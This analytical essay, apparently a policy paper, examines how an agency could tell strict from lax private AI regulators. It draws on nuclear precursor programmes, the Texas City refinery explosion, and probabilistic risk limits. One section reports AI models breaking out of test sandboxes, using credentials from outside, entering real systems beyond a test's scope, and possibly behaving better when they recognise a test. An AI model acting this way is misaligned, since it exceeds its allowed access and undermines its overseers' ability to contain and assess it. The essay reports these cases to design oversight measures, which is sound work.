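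Another assumption, that clients fail independently, is doubtful because AI companies use similar training methods and data, and many products are built on the same few models. A hidden flaw in one of those models could affect many clients at once, including clients of different regulators. Observing 100 clients for a year would be as informative as observing one client for 100 years if their failures were independent, but for a flaw in a model they all use, the 100 clients are closer to one trial than to 100.

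The best-known evidence on shared failures comes from ordinary software. Engineers had hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. AI models are not separately written programs, but their developers share so much that it would be surprising if the models' failures were more independent.

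A record without accidents cannot rule out shared failures either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a system that took a majority vote of three versions would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, the system would fail over 300 times as often, yet a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure.

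A catastrophe is also less informative when AI companies share flaws. Suppose a flaw common to all of them adds 0.5 percentage points to every regulator's yearly risk, and investigators can't tell afterwards whether it was to blame. The lax regulator's clients then have a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and the strict regulator's have a 0.6% chance. If a regulator was equally likely to be lax or strict beforehand, a catastrophe raises the odds that it is lax to only 2.5 to 1. If the government revoked a regulator's license after any catastrophe, two in seven revocations would therefore hit a strict regulator.

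### Risks with no base rate

The example also assumed that the agency knew two probabilities it wouldn't know. Nobody knows whether a lax regulator's clients would have a 1% or a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no base rate. If the true figures were 0.01% for the lax regulator's clients and 0.001% for the strict one's, twenty years without a catastrophe would move even odds to only 1.002 to 1, and the agency would not know whether this calculation or the earlier one applied.

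Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that large-scale harm from AI is hard to forecast because AI progress itself is hard to forecast. Models have gained abilities suddenly as they grew, sometimes to their developers' surprise, and dangers can appear in the same way. He takes the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event with extreme effects that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, though people find explanations for it afterwards. An AI-assisted biological attack doesn't quite fit this definition, since experts have been warning about it for years. But their warnings don't establish how often such attacks would happen, and the agency would need to know that to decide how many years without one are enough to tell a strict regulator from a lax one.

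Kolt concludes that governments should use several different regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail at the same time, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. A market of competing regulators could provide some of that variety, which is useful even if nobody can tell which regulator is best. But the software experiments suggest that this variety would provide less protection than it appears to, because regulators with different methods may all miss a danger that is hard to foresee.

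### More countries, more years, smaller harms

Pooling records across countries might provide enough data for AI in power grids or hospitals, where each country has its own operators. A regulator working in 15 countries, with separate clients in each, would gain 15 years of record every year and could reach 331 in about 22 years. Pooling would not work for the most capable general-purpose models, because a few companies sell the same ones everywhere. If 15 countries observed the same model for a year, they would add only one year to the record.

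Countries could instead compare groups of regulators, such as 15 that test models themselves and 15 that only review their clients' paperwork. If the paperwork group were lax and the testing group strict, the countries could expect three catastrophes in the paperwork group over 20 years and 0.3 in the testing group. That difference would help them decide which methods to license, but three catastrophes would have happened by then, and the comparison still wouldn't show whether any particular regulator was better or worse than its group.

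Waiting longer helps even less, because the standard of comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a self-driving car that matched human drivers at the start of a 20-year test could be much less safe than they are by the end. AI has changed much faster than driving, and over 331 years both the regulator and its clients would change beyond recognition.

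Counting a wider class of harm helps most. Suppose the agency counts incidents that kill one person as well as those that kill 50, and that incidents in this wider class are 100 times as common as catastrophes. If the two regulators differ by the same factor of ten, the lax regulator's clients would average one incident a year and the strict regulator's one every ten years. The agency could fail any regulator whose clients have two or more incidents in five years. This rule would catch 96% of lax regulators and wrongly fail 9% of strict ones within a single licence period.

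If the agency measured smaller harms instead, it would learn which regulator was better at preventing those, but it would have to assume that the same regulator was better at preventing catastrophes. That assumption seems fair for driving, since cars that cause fewer minor injuries also cause fewer serious ones. It is weaker when small and large harms have different causes, as everyday injuries and explosions do in offshore drilling. Near misses would be more relevant, but their causes may also differ from those of catastrophes.

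A regulator's record on smaller harms can be better evidence of how strict it is about catastrophes than years without a catastrophe, even if the link between the two kinds of harm is uncertain. If the agency thought that a regulator with a good record on smaller harms had an 80% chance of also being strict about catastrophes, the odds that it was strict would be 4 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 after twenty years without a catastrophe. Counting more of the smaller harms would not raise the 4 to 1 odds. The agency could raise them only by learning more about how the smaller harms are connected to the large ones.

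## Precursor events and leading indicators as substitutes

Nuclear regulators have long had to make that connection, because core meltdowns are also too rare to count. They study events that could have led to a meltdown but didn't. Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other one works, nobody is harmed, but one more failure would have cut power to the plant's cooling pumps.

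Precursor events like this happen every year. If an agency knows how often they happen and how likely each one is to end in an accident, it can estimate the accident rate without waiting for an accident:

expected accidents per year = precursor events per year × chance that a precursor leads to an accident

The last term is the conditional probability of an accident given that the precursor has happened. If there are several kinds of precursor, the agency multiplies the terms for each kind and adds the results.

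### Forty precursors a year

Suppose an AI regulator's clients have 40 precursor events a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The regulator's risk index is then 40 × 0.0001, or 0.004 expected catastrophes a year, or about one every 250 years.

Random variation in the event count has only a modest effect on the index. A regulator with 40 events in a year probably has a long-run average between 29 and 54, which would put the index between 0.003 and 0.005. An error in the conditional probability matters far more, and counting events for more years would not correct it. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the index is 0.04, or a catastrophe every 25 years. If it is 1 in 100,000, the index is 0.0004, or one every 2,500 years. The strict and lax regulators in the earlier example had yearly risks of 0.001 and 0.01, so a tenfold error could make this regulator look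 safer than the strict one or more dangerous than the lax one.

To compare regulators, the agency doesn't need to know the conditional probability that a precursor ends in catastrophe, as long as it is the same for both regulators' clients. If A's clients have 40 precursors and B's have 20, B's clients then carry half the risk. But the probability may differ, because a good regulator might make its clients add safeguards that stop a precursor from going any further, which lowers the probability but not the count. If B's clients lacked those safeguards and each of their precursors was three times as likely as A's to end in catastrophe, B would be the more dangerous regulator despite its lower count.

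If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for everyone and stays there, counting precursors would let the agency tell the two regulators apart in a few months instead of a few centuries. The strict regulator's clients would average 10 precursors a year and the lax regulator's 100.

### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this approach since 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that the program aims to find events at nuclear plants and rank them by how close they came to damaging the core. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, shows how the program handles a year's events.

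Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysts studied the other 24. For each event, the analysts enter what actually failed into a risk model of that plant and let everything else succeed or fail with its usual probability. The result is the conditional probability of core damage. If a piece of equipment was broken for months, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that time.

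They then count broken equipment as a precursor if it raised the probability by at least one in a million. The threshold for an event that disrupts the plant, such as a power cut, can be higher and varies from plant to plant. Ten events in 2024 counted as precursors, and six of these involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. They learned of one of the ten from an inspection, because the operator had not reported it.

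The last step is to look for a trend. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, and finds no significant trend in either their number or their combined risk. He concludes that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. That conclusion seems too strong for the data. With only 74 events, a simple comparison of the first five years with the last five would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate had roughly doubled.

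The combined risk is even harder to interpret. Two of the 74 events, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65% of it. By a standard formula for weighted counts, the total has about as much random variation as a plain count of five events. Weighting precursors by severity gives an agency a more relevant figure than simply counting them, but it loses much of the statistical advantage of having many events.

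Some of the details would cause trouble in a licensing dispute:

- A transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a conditional probability of six in a million and did not count, because it was below that plant's threshold. A power cut at South Texas had a probability of four in a million and did.
- One faulty generator at Susquehanna counted twice because it served two reactors.
- A generator failure at Sequoyah counted as a precursor at both of its reactors, although the NRC found no performance deficiency by the operator.

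A private regulator facing revocation would contest each of these choices. The NRC has to defend them less often because it uses the trends to judge the whole industry.

### Indicators that almost always show green

The NRC oversees individual reactors through a separate Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspections with numerical indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red. Green means the reactor needs no extra oversight, and red means the NRC judges that the reactor has lost an unacceptable amount of its safety margin.

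According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the boundary between green and white at the level that 95% of reactors had historically outperformed, and based the yellow and red boundaries largely on risk. For some indicators, it set no such risk-based boundary because it could not connect the figures to risk data.

Few reactors now have any result outside green. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that five were in the second of five overall categories for 2025, and Nuclear Engineering International puts the other 90 in the top one. The category depends on inspection findings as well as indicators, and a single white result of either kind removes a reactor from the top category. The five reactors had one or two white results each, which makes ten at most. Each reactor has 17 indicators,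 or about 1,600 across all reactors, so fewer than 1% of indicators could have been outside green.

If an indicator is green for nearly all of five or ten private regulators, a licensing agency could learn little from it about how they differ, but could still use it as an alarm. Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina spent 67.5% of quarters outside the top category in the process's first decade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). At another plant, the owner, Arizona Public Service, first dismissed worsening results as isolated events and statistical anomalies. The poor results brought more inspectors, who found more problems, and the company eventually replaced the plant's senior managers.

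An AI agency would find it hard to copy the green boundary because the NRC had years of reactor data to draw it from. If an AI agency drew its line where 95% of today's companies do better, it would approve whatever most of them already do.

### The injury record at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out of a stack open to the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. EHS Today reports that contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record.

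BP had safety indicators, but they measured the wrong hazard. The US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, found that the company's plant goals and incentive schemes used only measures of personal safety, which mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents that hurt one person at a time. Explosions come from failures of process safety, such as leaks, corrosion and broken instruments, and the refinery's record on those was poor. By the end of 2004 it had completed only 33% of the action items from its investigations of process incidents. It also had a system for recording when equipment went outside safe limits, but the system missed the relevant precursors, which were earlier episodes in which the tower had been too full.

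At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US secretary of state James Baker to examine all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave it false confidence. Other companies had made the same mistake. BP also had some relevant process data, but apparently did not understand or accept what the data implied about the risk of a major accident. The panel also thought workers were probably underreporting near misses. A business plan from before the explosion had listed failure to report incidents, out of fear of the consequences, as a key risk at Texas City.

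The industry has since adopted better indicators. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the RP 754 standard, first published in 2010, which sorts them into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover actual releases of dangerous material and are suitable for national public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 cover earlier warnings, such as demands on safety systems and overdue inspections, and are for use within each site. Measures like overdue inspections are leading indicators because they are meant to change before any harm occurs. The standard therefore leaves the earliest warnings out of public comparisons between companies, but a licensing agency would want to include them.

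### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety theorist of the 1930s. After analysing about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle. Many also concluded that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones.

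Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested a related claim using 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mines. Mines with a higher number of minor incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. But only some ways of classifying severity produced a neat triangle, in which more serious incidents predicted deaths more strongly. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less serious incidents at mines could predict deaths, with significant caveats.

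In construction, however, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible link between deaths and the standard rate of recordable injuries, which includes almost any injury that needs more than first aid. It concludes that the rate is invalid for comparing companies in nearly every practical case. In one of its examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 working hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and another with 24 in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

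The results may conflict because mines must report fires, roof falls and explosions even if nobody is injured, and these can kill, while a count of construction injuries includes many cut fingers. Neither result shows that preventing minor incidents would prevent deaths, since a badly run site may simply have more of both. The safest conclusion for a licensing agency is that a small event is useful evidence about a large one when the two share a mechanism. By that test, an overfilled tower is useful evidence about the risk of an explosion, but a cut finger is not.

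### Models that entered real systems

Several AI models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had been connected by mistake. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

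These events could plausibly lead to catastrophe, because a model that escaped human control would probably have to act on outside systems without permission. The model would also have to reach something critical, do serious damage and continue without being stopped. The testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, so a product in ordinary use would have to get past those safeguards to behave the same way.

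Nobody knows the probability that a precursor event ends in catastrophe. Anthropic's incidents and the British test runs add up to 13 events without one. Even if all 13 were alike and independent, they would not rule out a 20% chance that the next such event ends in catastrophe. They weren't independent, since all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

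The incidents are also too few to compare regulators. If two equally good regulators had six between them, they would split them four to two or more unevenly about 69% of the time. The rates are harder still to compare, because they depend so heavily on what the company or institute counts as exposure:

| Search or test | Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
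| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and the third from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The wider search included a huge number of transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking. This is sensible for finding incidents, but it makes the rate meaningless. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system.

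Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly companies search. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, and that its first search missed a January incident, which it found in August. A regulator that insisted on a more thorough search would again have had the worse record, because it would have counted more incidents.

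### Sandbox tests, safeguards and security

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to contain a program. Anthropic deliberately weakened one to test whether its models would exploit the weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

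This behaviour lies on much the same path as the real incidents, and a tester can produce as many cases as needed. A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to tell a rate of 39% from one of 3.1%, but telling 3.1% from the 3.3% that Anthropic measured for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, would take more than 100,000 per model. The results would be comparable across regulators only if the agency gave every client's model the same test, since a company could otherwise get a low score by building a sandbox with fewer weak points. A model that recognises the test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

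The rate fell nearly 13-fold between the two versions of Mythos, but the risk may not have fallen as much. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying it roughly doubled the results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. A more capable model might do more damage each time it left a sandbox, so the conditional probability could rise while the number of escapes fell. If it rose more than 13-fold, the newer model would be more dangerous overall. That seems unlikely for this pair of models, but the nuclear method assumes a stability that AI models don't have.

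Safeguard failures are relevant to misuse because someone seeking help with a weapon has to get past the safeguards first. But the figures companies already have are often counts of blocked requests. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the model on general release, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Suppose the old version blocked 10,000 requests, 500 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 4,500. If those still include all 500, Anthropic has only removed false alarms. If they include 300, 200 dangerous requests got through. The total is the same in both cases, so the agency should count dangerous requests that succeed. Those may be fairly common, but companies will miss many of them, and their figures would be comparable only if they shared a definition of "dangerous".

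A security breach can also be a step towards catastrophe, since someone who steals a model can run it without safeguards. Such thefts are probably rare, and a skilled thief may leave no trace. Failed break-ins are more common, but their number depends on how attractive a target the company is and how well it monitors its network. Overdue security repairs would make a better leading indicator, as overdue inspections do at refineries. An agency might have to keep the results secret to avoid helping attackers, as the NRC does with its security indicators.

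### A test for admitting an indicator to a licence

Before an agency writes an indicator into a private regulator's licence, it could ask five questions:

1. **Path:** Can it write down the steps from the event to the catastrophe, and name the safeguards that would still have to fail?
2. **Chance:** Would the highest and lowest credible estimates of the conditional probability lead to the same decision about the licence? If the agency only wants to compare regulators, is the probability roughly equal among their clients?
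3. **Number:** Will a regulator's clients produce enough events in one licence period to separate good oversight from bad?
4. **Measurement:** Does someone independent count the events in the same way for every regulator, with the same measure of exposure and similar chances of detection?
5. **Expiry:** Has the agency decided when it must check the link again, such as whenever a client releases a much more capable model?

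An indicator that passes all five tests could count towards revocation. If it fails the tests on chance or number but has a clear path to the catastrophe and sound measurement, the agency could use it to decide where to send inspectors, as the NRC does with a white result. The agency should exclude any indicator without a plausible path to the catastrophe, however precisely it can be measured. A refinery's injury rate would fail this test if the aim were to prevent explosions.

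A sandbox test run by the agency would produce enough events to score and could be measured reliably, but the agency would not know how likely a failure in the test is to lead to real harm, so a bad score should lead to an inspection. Entries into real systems are too rare to score, but each one is serious enough to investigate. Overdue security repairs could also lead to an inspection, if the agency set common deadlines and checked the records. The agency should not use the number of blocked requests. To revoke a licence based on any of these indicators, the agency would need a defensible estimate of how likely that indicator is to lead to harm. The NRC gets its estimates from detailed models of each plant, and an AI agency would have to build its own models with far less knowledge of how the system can fail.

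## Setting and checking a probability limit that nobody can observe

An agency with a model like the NRC's could score events and also set a limit on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. It could then require each private regulator to show by calculation that its clients stay below the limit. Nuclear and aviation authorities have used such limits, known as probabilistic safety goals, for decades. Such a goal applies even to a design that has never had an accident. But the probability comes from a model, and nobody can observe it.

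### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The NRC's 1986 safety goals compare a nuclear plant's risks with those people already face. For an average person living nearby, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other kinds of accident. The NRC set the same fraction for cancer deaths, relative to cancer deaths from all other causes. If someone's yearly chance of dying in other accidents is 1 in 2,000, the plant should add no more than 1 in 2,000,000.

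To check a plant against that goal, an analyst has to model an accident from the initial failure, such as a broken pump, through to the wind direction and the speed of the evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses a subsidiary goal of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), which doesn't require modelling what happens beyond the reactor. These goals are less binding than the licence condition in a regulatory market would be. The policy statement "was not a regulation", as the NRC later put it, and mainly shaped the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants had to make improvements.

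Civil aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a fault that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the number is derived from a limit of one accident per ten million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The 100 is an assumption, and an aircraft with 200 such conditions could meet the limit for every one of them and still have accidents at twice the overall limit.

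*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits like these across industries. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule common in British safety law. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly limits in different industries and countries run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so an AI agency copying another industry's limit would have a 100,000-fold range to choose from.

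### A small accident tree

When an accident is too rare for engineers to measure its probability by counting, they estimate it by breaking the accident into steps that happen more often. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong (the initiating event) and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safeguard and works back to its possible causes.

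The earlier example of a storm that cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid makes a small event tree. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years |
| Both backup generators fail, at 2% each | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| The crew doesn't restore power in time | 0.1 |
| Core damage | 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years |

The 2% comes from a fault tree. A generator fails if its battery is flat (0.5%), its fuel is dirty (0.5%) or its engine breaks (1%), and when the chances are this small an analyst can add them. In a full assessment, analysts do the same for every initiating event and add up the results. Some inputs are much better supported than others. Plants test their generators regularly, so the 2% could rest on hundreds of trials, while the crew's 10% is closer to a guess.

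Multiplying 2% by 2% assumes that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a problem with a shared fuel tank or a mechanic making the same mistake on each generator. The chance of losing both is then 0.2% from shared causes plus 0.03% from separate ones, nearly six times the original 0.04%. The expected frequency of core damage rises from once in 500,000 years to once in 86,000.

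Assuming independence produces a larger error as the plant adds safeguards. With a third identical generator, that assumption gives one accident in 25 million years. If the shared causes disable all three, the rate is about one in 100,000 years, hardly better than with two. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on aircraft systems, tells designers to assume that more failures will follow the first on the same flight unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. An AI company that puts two filters in front of a model has the same problem if it trained both on similar data, because an input that gets past one will often get past the other.

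The inputs are also uncertain. In the version with shared causes and two generators, the four that matter most are how often the grid fails, how often a generator fails, what share of failures have a common cause, and how often the crew is too slow. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident of each to within a factor of three. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations of the inputs, would give a 90% range from about one accident in 770,000 years to one in 9,500. The middle estimate is well below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the top of the range is slightly above it. The average of all the draws is about 1 in 35,000, more than twice the middle estimate, because the high draws raise the average more than the low ones lower it. Whoever sets an outcome target has to specify which of these figures it limits, because otherwise every regulator will quote the lowest one it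 can defend.

### How the estimates compare with experience

The world's nuclear power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If every reactor had exactly met the American goal of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be about two. The three Fukushima failures had a shared cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup generators, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three in total. Even if every reactor exactly met the goal, three or more accidents would happen by chance about one time in three, so the record is compatible with the goal.

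Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year. They do not fit the rate of 1 in 100,000 that risk models of individual plants often give, which would produce three or more accidents less than one time in 800. Those models may still be right about the plants they describe, because Chernobyl had a very different design and many older reactors had weaker safeguards. But the accident record can reveal only large errors in estimates of the average accident rate, and it took more than half a century to build up.

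The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much an assessment can depend on one assumption. The aircraft had software that could repeatedly push its nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing therefore did not classify the failure as catastrophic or hold it to the one-in-a-billion limit. It tested the assumption in a simulator, but did not reproduce the confusing alarms that two crews faced along with the failure in 2018 and 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. More accurate data on how often the sensor failed would not have corrected Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current version of the circular, has a section on how manufacturers should justify their assumptions.

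### What a reviewer accepts

A crash target can be checked by counting crashes among a private regulator's clients, but to check a probability limit, a reviewer has to assess a model and an argument. Engineers usually set out such an argument in a safety case, which breaks the claim that a system is safe for a particular use into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The reviewer must decide whether the model includes every important path to harm, whether its inputs are right and whether the safeguards fail independently. No reviewer can be certain of all this, so the probability estimate should account for their remaining doubt.

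Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, shows how much that doubt can matter. The reviewer states only what they are prepared to defend, and the method uses the worst case consistent with those statements. Suppose they are 95% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most the limit of 1 in 10,000, and make no claim about the other 5%. In the worst case, there is a 5% probability that a catastrophe is certain, so the overall chance is just over 5% a year, about 500 times the limit.

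Twenty quiet years help a lot, because a system that was certain to fail would already have failed. The worst remaining case is a system with about a 5% chance of failing each year, and the quiet years cut the probability of that case from 5% to about 2%. The overall yearly chance of failure drops to about 0.1%, still ten times the limit. Quiet years are better at ruling out an extremely dangerous system than at separating a strict regulator from a lax one, since both regulators had small risks.

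Without any operating record, a reviewer who thought the true risk was no more than 1 in 20,000 would have to be 99.995% sure of it to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 under this method. It is hard to imagine anyone being that sure of a safety case for a new AI model. The method is deliberately harsh, and a reviewer who knows something about how large the risk would be if that belief were wrong can use it to justify a lower estimate. But an agency that considers only the calculated risk will usually miss the larger problem, which is the chance that the calculation is wrong.

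### Asking experts and scoring them

When analysts have no data for a step, they ask experts. In a Delphi study, the experts make separate estimates, read or discuss one another's reasons and then revise their numbers. The best-documented attempt to build AI risk models this way is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

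To estimate what AI adds, they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The models also predicted significantly more damage once AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. A limit based on these models would become less useful after that, because the benchmark score would stop rising even if the systems kept improving.

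Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked through only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required dozens of estimates from each person. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly widened theirs.

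Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates were less uncertain overall. In licensing, such errors could lead a regulator to underestimate risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer mainly to help experts see where they disagree.

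Asking more experts would reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of an error that most of them share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts to estimate how severe 24 kinds of AI harm would be over five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overrate a risk because of a recent, widely reported failure. Averaging their answers won't remove that error if they all read the same news.

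An agency could instead decide which experts to trust by scoring their forecasts. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Brier scores can't show who forecasts catastrophes well, for the same reason that years without a catastrophe can't show which regulators are better. After a year without one, someone who forecast 1% scores 0.0001 and someone who forecast 0.1% scores 0.000001, and both scores are nearly perfect.

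Scoring works better on the individual steps of the tree. Suppose an assessor gives each of 20 safeguards a 90% chance of surviving a month of attempted attacks, and 14 survive. If the assessor's 90% forecasts were accurate, 14 or fewer would survive only about one time in 90, so the agency has good reason to distrust this assessor's other estimates. The same assessor may still be the best available at estimating how many people want to build a biological weapon, but that estimate can never be scored.

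### Putting a number on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It might bar a model from raising the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers a requirement for extra safeguards once a model has it.

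Companies can test for a capability, but only the risk threshold concerns what the public cares about. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates could also inform decisions directly, but should not determine them until the estimates are more reliable. In a regulatory market, this would rule out revoking a licence solely because a risk estimate rose from 0.9 to 1.1 times the limit.

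Where AI adds to an existing danger, they also recommend limiting the increase rather than the total, and stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The size of the increase depends on the baseline the agency uses. If a rival's model already gives the same help, releasing another one may add almost nothing, so every company can justify being reckless by pointing to the others. An agency could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as the help available before any of the models came out.

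Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, doubt that the nuclear method suits general-purpose AI without major changes, because people use AI in open-ended ways and it can fail without appearing to. They describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and others that sorts risks into bands instead of giving a single probability, and records the assumptions behind each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on what qualifies.

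*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months, and about 40% under the cap. The paper also tries a lower pair, 25% and 10%, and treats all four figures as illustrations. They are judgments, and an agency could not tell from experience which pair was closer to the truth until it was too late.

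### "Low", "unlikely" and the outside reviewers

AI developers still mostly publish their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) through a series of numbered claims, much like a safety case. Two of these claims are that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If a reader takes these to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, the risk of catastrophic harm is 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. Both readings seem fair, but an agency with a limit of 1% would revoke the licence under the first and renew it under the second.

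The overall rating for misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, two of the four ratings became more serious between the reports, though neither rose above "low". These ratings show the direction of the change in risk but not its size.

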